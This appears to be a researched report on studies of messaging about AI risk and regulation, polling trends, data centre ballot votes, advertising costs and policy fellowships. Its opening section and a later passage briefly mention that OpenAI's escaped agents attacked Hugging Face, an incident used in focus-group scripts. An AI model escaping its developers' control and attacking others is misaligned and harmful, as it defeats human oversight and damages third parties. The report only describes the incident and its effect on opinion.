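In July and August 2026, Engagious, a research firm that runs dial tests, tried a longer argument for AI safety rules on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed rules. The firm's report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), names no client and gives no numerical scores.

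In July the script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, the writers replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said that people no longer dismissed future risks as implausible.

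Listeners must trust the speaker to accept a forecast from someone who sells AI, but they can accept an incident if they believe it happened. That would explain the change, but the August script differed in other ways too. It included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The sessions also took place weeks apart while AI was in the news. A cleaner test would have randomly assigned people to scripts that were identical except for the incident.

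Participants in July supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way for companies to switch a system off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for such rules without persuading anyone that AI could kill everybody. They may still want to persuade people of this, because those who fear catastrophe might give the rules higher priority.

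Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid progress, which did badly. Participants doubted its claims of enormous gains in health, food production and the economy, and didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. Since the firm was looking for a winning argument for safety rules, it had less reason to make the opposing script as persuasive as possible.

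### Arguments in favour of AI

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) tested the case for AI more fairly, in a survey of 2,004 British adults in February 2026. Teneo advises companies on communications, so it benefits from showing that executives need help with their messages. About a sixth of the respondents were randomly assigned to a control group that read nothing. The rest each read one of five arguments, 126 to 144 words long, and then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in Britain.

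| Argument | People counted | Support | Change from control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 323 | 45.2% | | |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 329 | 55.6% | +10.4 points | 0.008 |
| AI will transform everyday life | 319 | 52.0% | +6.8 points | 0.083 |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 337 | 47.8% | +2.6 points | 0.508 |
| AI can make us all better off | 325 | 45.5% | +0.3 points | 0.931 |
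| AI can be developed safely and responsibly | 331 | 45.3% | +0.1 points | 0.976 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the text had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Teneo concluded that only the public services argument changed minds. That argument promised faster diagnosis, help with waiting lists and more time for nurses and police officers to do skilled work. When Teneo asked people why they liked it, most talked about the National Health Service.

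Based on the published counts, the gain in support for more use of AI was 10.4 points, or 11 using Teneo's rounded figures of 45% and 56%. The 10.4-point gain is about 2.7 times the standard error, which measures how much the gap between two groups of this size would vary by chance. Across both groups, 50.5% of the 652 people supported more use of AI, so the standard error is √(0.505 × 0.495 × (1/323 + 1/329)), or about 3.9 points.

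But Teneo tested five arguments, so it had five chances of a lucky result. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by five, giving 5 × 0.0078 = 0.039, which is still slightly below 0.05.

The result also depends on how Teneo treated undecided people. It excluded anyone who answered "don't know", which removed ten readers of the public services argument but only three people from the control group. If they are counted as not supporting more use of AI, support is 54.0% (183 of 339) among readers of the argument and 44.8% (146 of 326) in the control group. The gain falls to 9.2 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, and the corrected p-value rises to roughly 0.09. The argument probably did increase support, but the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests.

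The size of the gain is even less certain. The 95% confidence interval calculated from Teneo's own counts runs from about 3 to 18 points. With groups this small, a gain had to reach about 7.7 points to be statistically significant. If an argument truly raised support by four points, the survey would have missed it more than four times out of five, and any significant gain would have measured at least about 7.7 points, nearly double the true effect. Small trials that compare several arguments therefore usually overstate how well the best one works.

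The trial also couldn't show that the other four arguments failed. The argument about everyday life gained 6.8 points, 3.6 fewer than the winner, and that gap is less than one standard error. Both arguments also promised help with public services. Only one argument passed the test, but Teneo's claim that "only one argument really changed minds" is too strong.

The reassurance message is the clearest example of an argument that people liked but that did not persuade them. It promised strong regulation, proper testing and human responsibility for big decisions. Some 63% of its readers found it believable and 60% found it relevant to them, the highest relevance score of the five messages. But they supported AI no more than people who had read nothing. A company that had tested the messages only by asking for ratings might have chosen this one for its advertising.

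Teneo also asked about 500 British technology professionals to guess the most persuasive argument. Only 21% correctly chose public services, about what random guessing among the five arguments would produce, and more chose everyday life. This matches the finding that American political professionals did no better than the public at predicting which messages persuade.

Teneo considers the British public still open to persuasion, since about one person in five was undecided. *UK Compass*, a report that combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 British adults and tests of five policy messages, concludes that the public has already made up its mind. Both reports can be right, because *UK Compass* was mainly about regulation, which most people want, while Teneo asked about using AI more, and a person can be sure that AI needs rules but unsure whether hospitals should use it.

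### Facts about energy use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages for and against AI in the same experiment. The three economists work at Canadian universities, and a Canadian public research council paid for the study. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four groups that read a short text. Two groups read that AI could save energy, for example by running buildings more efficiently, and two read that AI uses a lot of electricity and adds to carbon emissions. In each pair, the researchers attributed the text to a scientist for one group and to a journalist for the other.

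People gave their opinions on scales from −100 to 100. The control group's average rating of AI's effect on the environment was slightly positive, at 8.5. The favourable text raised this rating by 20.5 points, and the critical text lowered it by 29.4. The critical text also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, although it dealt only with energy.

Policy opinions moved much less. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which already averaged about 42, rose by 5.4 points after the critical text, less than a fifth of the change in beliefs. The p-value was 0.027, but the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for change only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled it, to just over the usual 0.05 threshold. The favourable text had a larger effect on support for a policy that closely matched its content,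 raising support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points.

Brodeur and colleagues found that a warning about electricity can make people want environmental rules for AI companies, but they didn't ask whether it also makes people want safety tests for advanced models. The evidence on the adverts about children's friendships has the same limitation.

In the experiment, opinions moved by about the same amount whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist. Famous signatories help an open letter win news coverage, but it is less clear that they persuade readers. The experiment didn't compare scientists with company leaders, so it doesn't test the reaction of conservatives in the Engagious sessions.

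### Why the rankings disagree

| Study | Who ran it | Sample | What it measured | Random groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | University researchers | About 10,800 in the US and Britain | Worry after reading headlines | Yes |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The speaker and the moderator | 89 audience members | Estimated risk before and after | No |
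| Trippenbach and colleagues | Campaigners and a think tank | 1,063 Americans | Preference among messages | No |
| Social Change Lab's trial | A research group for campaigners | 3,467 in Britain | Willingness to act, and a petition | Yes |
| Engagious | A research firm, client not named | Four types of focus group in the US | Approval and discussion | No |
| Teneo | A communications consultancy | 2,004 in Britain | Support for more use of AI | Yes |
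| Brodeur and colleagues | University researchers | 2,142 Americans | Beliefs and policy opinions | Yes |

Messages about the environment came first in Social Change Lab's trial, while messages about jobs came first in the MaxDiff survey. This is in large part because the MaxDiff survey, which polled Americans, included no messages about the environment. Social Change Lab did not test a message about children and chatbots. Both studies tested messages about jobs and extinction, and in both, jobs did better and extinction came last, although the studies used different methods in different countries.

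Still, the jobs message scored 58 on Social Change Lab's index, lower than its first place in the United States would suggest. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a reason from their own focus groups, where people cared a lot about losing their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They might choose a message about jobs as the most compelling and still do nothing about it.

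Teneo's results are harder to reconcile with Social Change Lab's, because both organisations surveyed British adults within a few weeks of each other. Teneo asked respondents to choose the most important drawback of AI from a list of six. Only 6% chose its use of electricity and other resources, the smallest share for any drawback. The most common choice was the risk of unpredictable harm (24%), followed by fraud and abuse (22%) and the loss of middle-income jobs (15%).

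A question about the single worst drawback doesn't measure how people feel about the others. If everyone in a town disliked a planned data centre but 94% worried more about fraud, only 6% would choose resource use in Teneo's survey, yet the whole town might still sign a petition against the building. Residents can also take their complaints about a data centre to a planning committee, whereas it is hard to know whom to petition about fraud. The American poll that Social Change Lab cites in Waging Nonviolence fits this explanation. Most people opposed having an AI data centre in their area, and their most common reasons were environmental.

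Environmental messages may also have had an advantage because their argument was new to many people. Few people will name a problem as their greatest worry if they have hardly thought about it, but learning about it can change their views a lot. Brodeur and colleagues found that their short texts changed beliefs substantially, and that people rated their own knowledge of the subject lower after reading any of the four. Both results suggest that opinions about AI's energy use were not very firm. If so, the advantage of environmental messages may shrink as the arguments become familiar. None of the studies directly tested the explanations about local targets or novelty.

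The results on catastrophe also conflict. Extinction came last in two rankings, but the top worry in Teneo's survey was that AI could do "large-scale or irreversible harm in ways we cannot predict". That is close to what safety campaigners fear, though it doesn't mention extinction. The Engagious groups also took catastrophic risk seriously after hearing about a system that had escaped its makers' control. People may therefore be open to a warning that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, but find a prediction of extinction too remote or strange. Researchers could test this by giving two randomly assigned groups the same argument, with extinction mentioned in only one version.

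### How large the effects are and how long they last

Climate campaigners have tested their messages on a much larger scale. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., 2026) tried ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points. The messages worked about equally well on supporters of different parties. None increased donations to environmental causes.

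Teneo's ten-point gain is more than twice the largest effect in that study and well above the average shifts of 0.8 to 2.3 points in the American experiments on political advertising. Opinions about AI may be easier to change than opinions about climate change, which Americans have argued about for decades. But the low precision of Teneo's trial is an equally good explanation, and anyone planning a campaign should expect a smaller gain. The rise in support for regulation in the energy experiment, 5.4 points on a 200-point scale (2.7% of the scale), looks more typical.

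Small effects can matter because a one-point shift among ten million people is 100,000 people, if the message reaches all of them and they pay as much attention as survey participants do. In its funding appeal, Social Change Lab listed as a risk of its project that messages might fail outside controlled settings.

In the climate study, a short text didn't get people to donate even when it changed their attitudes, which is also a caution for safety groups that hope to turn concern into a movement. The petition in Social Change Lab's trial was free to sign, so a signature is weaker evidence of commitment than a donation.

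The biggest gap in the evidence is how long the effects last. Teneo asked its question straight after people had read the text, and the Harvard audience answered on the evening of the talk. Election research gives reason to expect the effects to fade. In 2006, political scientists randomised the timing and volume of television adverts for the governor of Texas, and found that the adverts strongly affected voters' preferences but that the effects soon disappeared. An advertiser with enough money can repeat the message until polling day, but if a group can afford only one burst of adverts, the effect may be gone by the time legislators vote.

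King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to do tasks under either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss". Weeks later, they asked the workers about the use of AI in public policy. Having worked for an algorithm made little difference to their views, while factual information about the technology could change them significantly. The delay makes this a fair test of whether the experience had a lasting effect, but it remains uncertain how long the change from factual information would last.

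## How national opinion has moved and what moved it

A message that persuades people in an experiment may not change national opinion. Trend polls can show whether opinion has changed, but few questions about AI have kept the same wording since before 2021.

### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, runs one of the longest American series of polls on AI. It asks adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) extends the series to June 2026. The last two columns give the percentage who were more concerned than excited in two age groups.

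| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Concerned, under 30 | Concerned, 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all of the national change came in one 14-point jump between Pew's 2022 and 2023 polls. Pew conducted the first in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second around the start of August. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out between those dates, but so did a great deal of news about what chatbots could do. The total has since stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2026 poll covered 3,488 people and has a margin of error of roughly two points, so those small differences may be noise.

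Overall concern changed little between 2023 and 2026 because large shifts in different age groups offset each other. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is only part of the sample, so chance may account for a few points of either change, but probably not all of it.

Other polls found a shift in the same direction. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* cites a survey in which the share of people who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose five points between July 2022 and August 2023, roughly the period of Pew's jump. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%.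 The baseline appears to be a poll of 1,090 people that Deltapoll ran for the British government. The second poll surveyed 2,055 people. With samples of these sizes, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.7 points, only slightly less than the four-point rise in the share who saw more risks.

The British government's surveys are of limited use for tracking how opinion has moved. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The tide is changing* (2023), the government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI used the same method in its first three waves. The third wave, published as the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that opinion depended heavily on what AI was used for, and that people were averse to AI marking homework or judging whether a borrower would repay a loan. The science department, DSIT (2026), has since started a separate public engagement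 survey. Its first results cover November 2025 to March 2026, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with.

### Support for regulation came before the campaigns

Most Americans wanted AI to be controlled well before anyone spent millions campaigning for it. GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports that 83% of Americans agreed in 2018 that AI "requires careful management", and 91% agreed with the same statement in 2023. GovAI is a research centre concerned with the risks of AI, and its statement is hard to disagree with, so these figures are weak evidence of support for any particular law. But campaigns that began in 2023 can't have caused the large majority in 2018.

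*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of Americans and found broad support for regulating AI, including slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. Support was higher among people who saw more risk in AI and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

*UK Compass* cites a British survey series from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which support for AI regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. Those figures are the shares who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, which is milder than demanding a law. *UK Compass* then treats two later results as a continuation of the same rise: 85% wanted stronger laws rather than voluntary guidelines, and 89% put safety ahead of speed. Because the questions were different, the gap between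 72% and 89% doesn't mean that 17% of the country changed its mind.

The demand also extends across countries and the political spectrum. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Respondents favored proposals that put safety first over those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap between proposals for government control and for company control. Seeing AI as risky predicted support for regulation, while left–right ideology and trust in government did not.

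### Extinction and loss of control

Fear of extinction is harder to follow over time because pollsters have asked about it in different ways. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) found in November that 19% of British adults thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction and 54% thought it unlikely. A month earlier, Deltapoll had asked people in nine countries whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, in wording close to the Center for AI Safety's statement. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023) reports that agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and that no more than 13% disagreed in any country.

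The two results are compatible, since someone can think a fire unlikely and still want a fire brigade. But a safety campaign could cite the second as proof that the public is alarmed, and an acceleration campaign could cite the first as proof that it is calm.

Accounts conflict more directly on whether the public has become less afraid of losing control of AI. By one account, the Seismic Foundation found that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, wrote in November 2025 that concern was "holding steady" at around 60%, citing a 2023 British government survey and the foundation's own June 2025 survey.

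The original questions support neither trend. The government survey appears to be the nine-country Deltapoll one, in which more than half of respondents in nearly all the countries said they were worried about humans losing control of AI. The 60% figure in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the release that announced the 2025 survey, is the share of people worried about AI replacing human relationships. The next figure, 57%, is about mass unemployment, and the release gives none for loss of control. The foundation's survey also included Poland, which the 2023 survey did not, and left out five countries covered in 2023.

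A fall from 67% to 36% would be more than twice the size of Pew's jump in 2023 and in the opposite direction, at a time when British views of AI's balance of risks and benefits were getting slightly more negative. Most likely, somebody compared answers to two different questions, perhaps counting any worry in the first and only strong worry in the second. Majorities in most of the nine countries were worried about losing control of AI in October 2023. It is not known whether that worry has since grown or shrunk, so campaigners have no sound basis for using either trend to judge the extinction message.

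### How much people care

Majorities can want rules for years while putting AI low on their list of problems, as the foundation's 2025 survey of five countries found. Futurion, a Swedish think tank that worked with the foundation, used a version of the survey question in *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026) ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse"). It asked how big a problem each of a list of issues was, then counted the people who answered "a very big problem". Respondents could give that answer to every issue, so AI came out low because fewer people thought it was a very big problem, not because they had to choose between AI and issues like war or climate change.

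The same survey found that Swedes expected AI to worsen nearly all of the other issues over five years. They were more pessimistic than people in the five countries had been a year earlier. *UK Compass* reaches a similar view of Britain, where people encounter AI through hiring tools, prices and medical appointments and may not call it AI. A low rank for "AI" can therefore understate how much AI affects politics. For example, a voter's anger about electricity bills would not count towards AI's rank, even if a data centre caused the anger.

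Pollsters have not asked comparably worded questions about how much AI risk matters to people for long enough to show whether campaigns have made them care more. This is a serious gap, because making people care more is the main aim of safety campaigns.

### Other explanations for the change

Personal experience of AI may have moved opinion, but the evidence is mixed. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, found that 49% thought AI had a negative effect on the world and 18% a positive one, while the small group of frequent users held highly positive opinions. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that 31% of people who had used AI tools were excited about AI, compared with 11% of those who had not.

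Americans have not become more enthusiastic about AI as chatbots have spread. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, although Pew changed the wording of that question, while the share who are more excited than concerned has slipped from 10% to 9%. Half of American adults still never use a chatbot. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* found that across 17 countries, employees' use of AI at work rose over time from 54% to 67%, while trust fell and worry grew. The report suggests that exposure taught people about the tools' faults as well as their benefits. Enthusiasts also tend to try new technology first, so regular users may have liked AI before they started using it.

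Fear for jobs fits the American figures better. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Comparing the age groups between those two years is revealing:

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

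The four groups rank in the same order on both measures. Four groups are too few to prove much, and a general dislike of AI could produce both answers. Still, a cause that mainly affects people starting their careers would explain why young people's views shifted while the national total did not. Campaigns seem a weaker explanation, since none of the big ones aimed mainly at people under 30.

Company leaders' warnings may have increased fears about job loss. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 56% of the public agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. But respondents may not have heard the prediction before the pollster read it to them. Pew notes that job loss was already among the top reasons for concern in 2021, four years before Amodei's forecast.

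Stories of suicides linked to chatbots drew attention but barely changed the general level of concern. In July 2025 Sander Volten, the Seismic Foundation's chief executive, said that it had found five groups of the public "where it's tinder-dry", and that one scandal could set them ablaze. The Raine family sued OpenAI the following month, and searches for AI regulation rose. Yet concern in Pew's surveys rose only from 50% in June 2025, before the lawsuit, to 52% the following June. Also before the lawsuit, 67% of parents in the foundation's survey said they would worry if their child formed a romantic relationship with an AI. The stories may have made an existing worry more urgent, which Pew's question would not measure.

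The effect of the Hugging Face attack on public opinion is unknown, because OpenAI disclosed the attack in July 2026, a few weeks after Pew's latest interviews. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion on AI to react to events as opinion on nuclear power has. If they are right, the 2027 reading should show a reaction to the attack.

### The votes against data centres

The clearest sign of strong feeling about AI came from local ballots on 3 November 2026. Voters opposed the industry on 40 of 41 data centre measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) puts the combined vote against data centres at 77%.

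Ohio had 21 of the measures, more than half the total, and Illinois had seven. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana, Piqua and others banned them outright. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory, so not all of the 40 defeats are binding.

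Local people did most of the organising. Mahoney found that citizens' initiatives, rather than elected officials, introduced more than half of the measures. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a cross-party grassroots movement, backed changes to the charters of ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. The article is an opinion piece by an opponent of the building boom, but the results are public. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. National organisations helped with research. For instance, the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First calculated that the Texas tax exemption for data centres would cost about $3.3 billion. But little of this resembled a national campaign with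 a paid agency and a tested message.

The voters' reasons had little to do with the risks that safety campaigns stress. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of building. Trapnell adds water, land and noise. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time". Someone who uses a chatbot every day could vote for a ban for these reasons.

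Such votes usually happen in towns where opponents have already organised, so 77% is not an estimate of national opinion, though it may be close. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near their community.

Acceleration campaigners tried to change this. Build American AI opened its data centre campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin at the end of August, and Ruddock cites an analysis that put its television spending at $2.54 million or more. Voters in all three states then passed restrictions. The adverts may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what the margins would have been without them, and some may have been aimed at statewide opinion rather than at Granville. But in many of these towns the industry needed to win over more than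 20 voters in every hundred, and no advertising experiment has produced an effect close to that size.

### What $8 million of advertising buys

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traditional campaign advertising costs about $100 for each person persuaded, which gives a rough idea of how far a paid campaign could have moved national opinion. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety groups, paid for the study, which compared adverts with chatbots.

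They started from an experiment in which people watched a three-minute video about college fees for undocumented immigrants. Support for the policy rose by about 13 points straight afterwards, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. People pay less attention to adverts in real life than in a survey, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of the lasting effect would survive:

5 points × 0.01 = 0.05 points, or 1 person in 2,000

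Campaign professionals said that unskippable YouTube adverts cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, or five cents a view. At that price, the 2,000 views needed to persuade one person cost $100.

The Future of Life Institute's Protect What's Human campaign had a budget of up to $8 million. At $100 a person, that would persuade 80,000 people, or about 0.03% of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States. Detecting a change that small would take two polls of about 21 million people each. Spending all the money in the campaign's first five target states, which have about 24 million adults in total, would raise the effect there to a third of a percentage point, still far too small for an ordinary state poll to detect.

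The 1% is the weakest part of this calculation. The researchers asked 12 experts what share of a survey effect carries over to real adverts, and used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, and the highest was 60%.

| Share of survey effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded | People persuaded by $8 million | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer, used in the study) | $100 | 80,000 | 0.03% |
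| 14% (median answer) | About $7 | 1.1 million | 0.4% |
| 60% (highest answer) | About $1.70 | 4.8 million | 1.8% |

Even at the median estimate, the effect would be well within a national poll's margin of error. Only the most optimistic expert's estimate comes close to the smallest effect Pew could detect.

The figure, which comes from a study of immigration, may also not apply to AI. Opinions about a newer subject may be easier to shift, which would make persuasion cheaper, but they may also shift back more easily when the other side advertises or the news changes. The study measured support for one specific policy, whereas Protect What's Human asked viewers to "regulate AI", which most of them already wanted. That left few people to persuade, and the estimate doesn't cover the cost of making people care more about something they already believe. The calculation also treats every view as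 equally persuasive, although the tenth showing to one viewer probably does less than the first.

News coverage could multiply the effect, since a campaign pays nothing for each extra reader. If a letter or an advert led to coverage that people saw a billion times, and each exposure worked as well as a paid one, it would persuade 500,000 people at the study's rate, or 0.2% of adults. A campaign has to persuade about 5.3 million people to move a national poll by two points. To do that, coverage would have to persuade roughly 65 times as many people as the $8 million of adverts at the cautious rate, or about four times as many at the median rate. Four times as many is conceivable for a story that runs for weeks, but less likely for a letter that leads the news for two days, in reports that also quote its critics.

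### How much to credit to campaigns

Paid campaigns can't explain the jump in concern, because they reached their present size only in late 2025, more than two years after it. Since then national concern has hardly moved. By November 2026 AI super PACs had spent $79 million on House and Senate races, Stan reports. Even if all of it had been spent on changing opinions about AI instead of promoting and attacking candidates, at $100 per person persuaded it would have changed the minds of about 790,000 people, or 0.3% of adults. Acceleration campaigns could likewise have held concern down without the polls showing it, but at that price only by a fraction of a point.

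The open letters of 2023 are a more plausible cause, but they probably account for a minority of the 14-point rise in concern. They came out in the months when concern jumped and drew worldwide coverage, and in experiments, headlines about catastrophe do raise worry. But the launch of ChatGPT fits the timing equally well, and worry also grew across the 17 countries in the Melbourne study, most of which had no sizeable organised campaign. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, which was not the letters' main subject. That November, 19% of British adults thought extinction likely, fewer than one would expect if extinction warnings had driven the jump. No poll was designed to separate the letters' effect from ChatGPT's.

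Publicity campaigns account for an even smaller share of the support for regulation, because more than four in five Americans already wanted AI to be carefully managed in 2018. Residents' groups did the most to change opinion on data centres, campaigning with little money about their own bills and land. National campaigns on either side contributed little.

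## Think tanks, fellowships and private briefings for lawmakers

Because paid campaigns rarely change national opinion measurably, some campaigners go straight to lawmakers, their staff and officials. They pay for experts to work in government offices, publish reports for legislators to quote, and write model bills, which legislators can introduce as their own. They also hold private briefings, sometimes ending with a request to sign a public statement.

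### What lawmakers know and think about AI

Lawmakers have reason to accept the help. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated that the average congressional staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. He may have guessed low, since his job was to brief them. Even if the figure were several times higher, a half-hour meeting would take up much of a staffer's time for AI.

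Local politicians have the same problem. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Between the surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The second survey took place after both ChatGPT's release and the pause letter, so, like Pew's polls, it can't separate their effects. Support rose before anyone was spending millions on AI advertising, so such advertising can't explain the increase.

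Teneo also polled 102 British MPs in early 2026, asking which arguments about AI would most persuade MPs. Among the arguments against AI, 31% chose fraud and abuse, 29% unpredictable harm and 17% the loss of middle-income jobs. Among its benefits to society, 64% chose faster diagnosis and new treatments in the National Health Service. Only 10% thought the government's testing of advanced models would be the most persuasive reassurance.

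With so few MPs, each figure could be off by up to about nine points, so fraud and unpredictable harm are effectively tied. The MPs were also guessing what would move their colleagues, so their answers are weak evidence of their own beliefs. Still, such a group is unlikely to dismiss a campaigner's warning about losing control of AI as ridiculous.

### Fellows in congressional offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work on policy. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described its fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works and talk to possible host offices. Horizon pays those who find a match to work there full-time for a year or two. At the time, most earned a base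 salary of $105,000. A 1970 law lets non-profits cover such salaries, so the host gets an expert for free.

Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had just seen plans for licensing AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

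Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, who thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

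Zwetsloot replied that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts chose the work, and one fellow had helped run the government's free COVID test programme. Horizon's donors also included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. The fund is apparently connected to Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder whose money later reached Leading the Future's network. That makes it harder to describe Horizon as simply a safety campaign.

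His reply deals with the charge that donors gave orders, but a funder doesn't need to do that if a programme attracts people who already share the funder's concerns. The host offices' policy proposals are a better test of influence. In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a plan for AI policy that mentioned long-term risk but most prominently called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research. They did not propose to license AI developers, so if the fellows were pushing for strict safety rules, they didn't succeed.

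In the online discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter raised a different concern, that funders want influence inside AI companies. The commenter cited the campaigner Holly Elmore, who says many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence.

The programme survived the criticism and a change of administration. Rutgers University's advertisement to its students lists placements in the White House, the Department of War and Senate committees, with salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a new senior level for people with at least 12 years' experience, who may lead teams and advise senior decision-makers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for potential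 donors, reports that every fellow who had finished stayed in policy or public service. The programme may therefore matter most for the careers it starts, whose effect on law will take years to appear.

### Think tanks and model bills

RAND, a research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That October, its president, Jason Matheny, told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", the Washington Examiner reported. Matheny had reason to emphasize RAND's influence, but the executive order President Biden issued later that month did require companies to report the training of their largest models to the government, the kind of rule Open Philanthropy favoured. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

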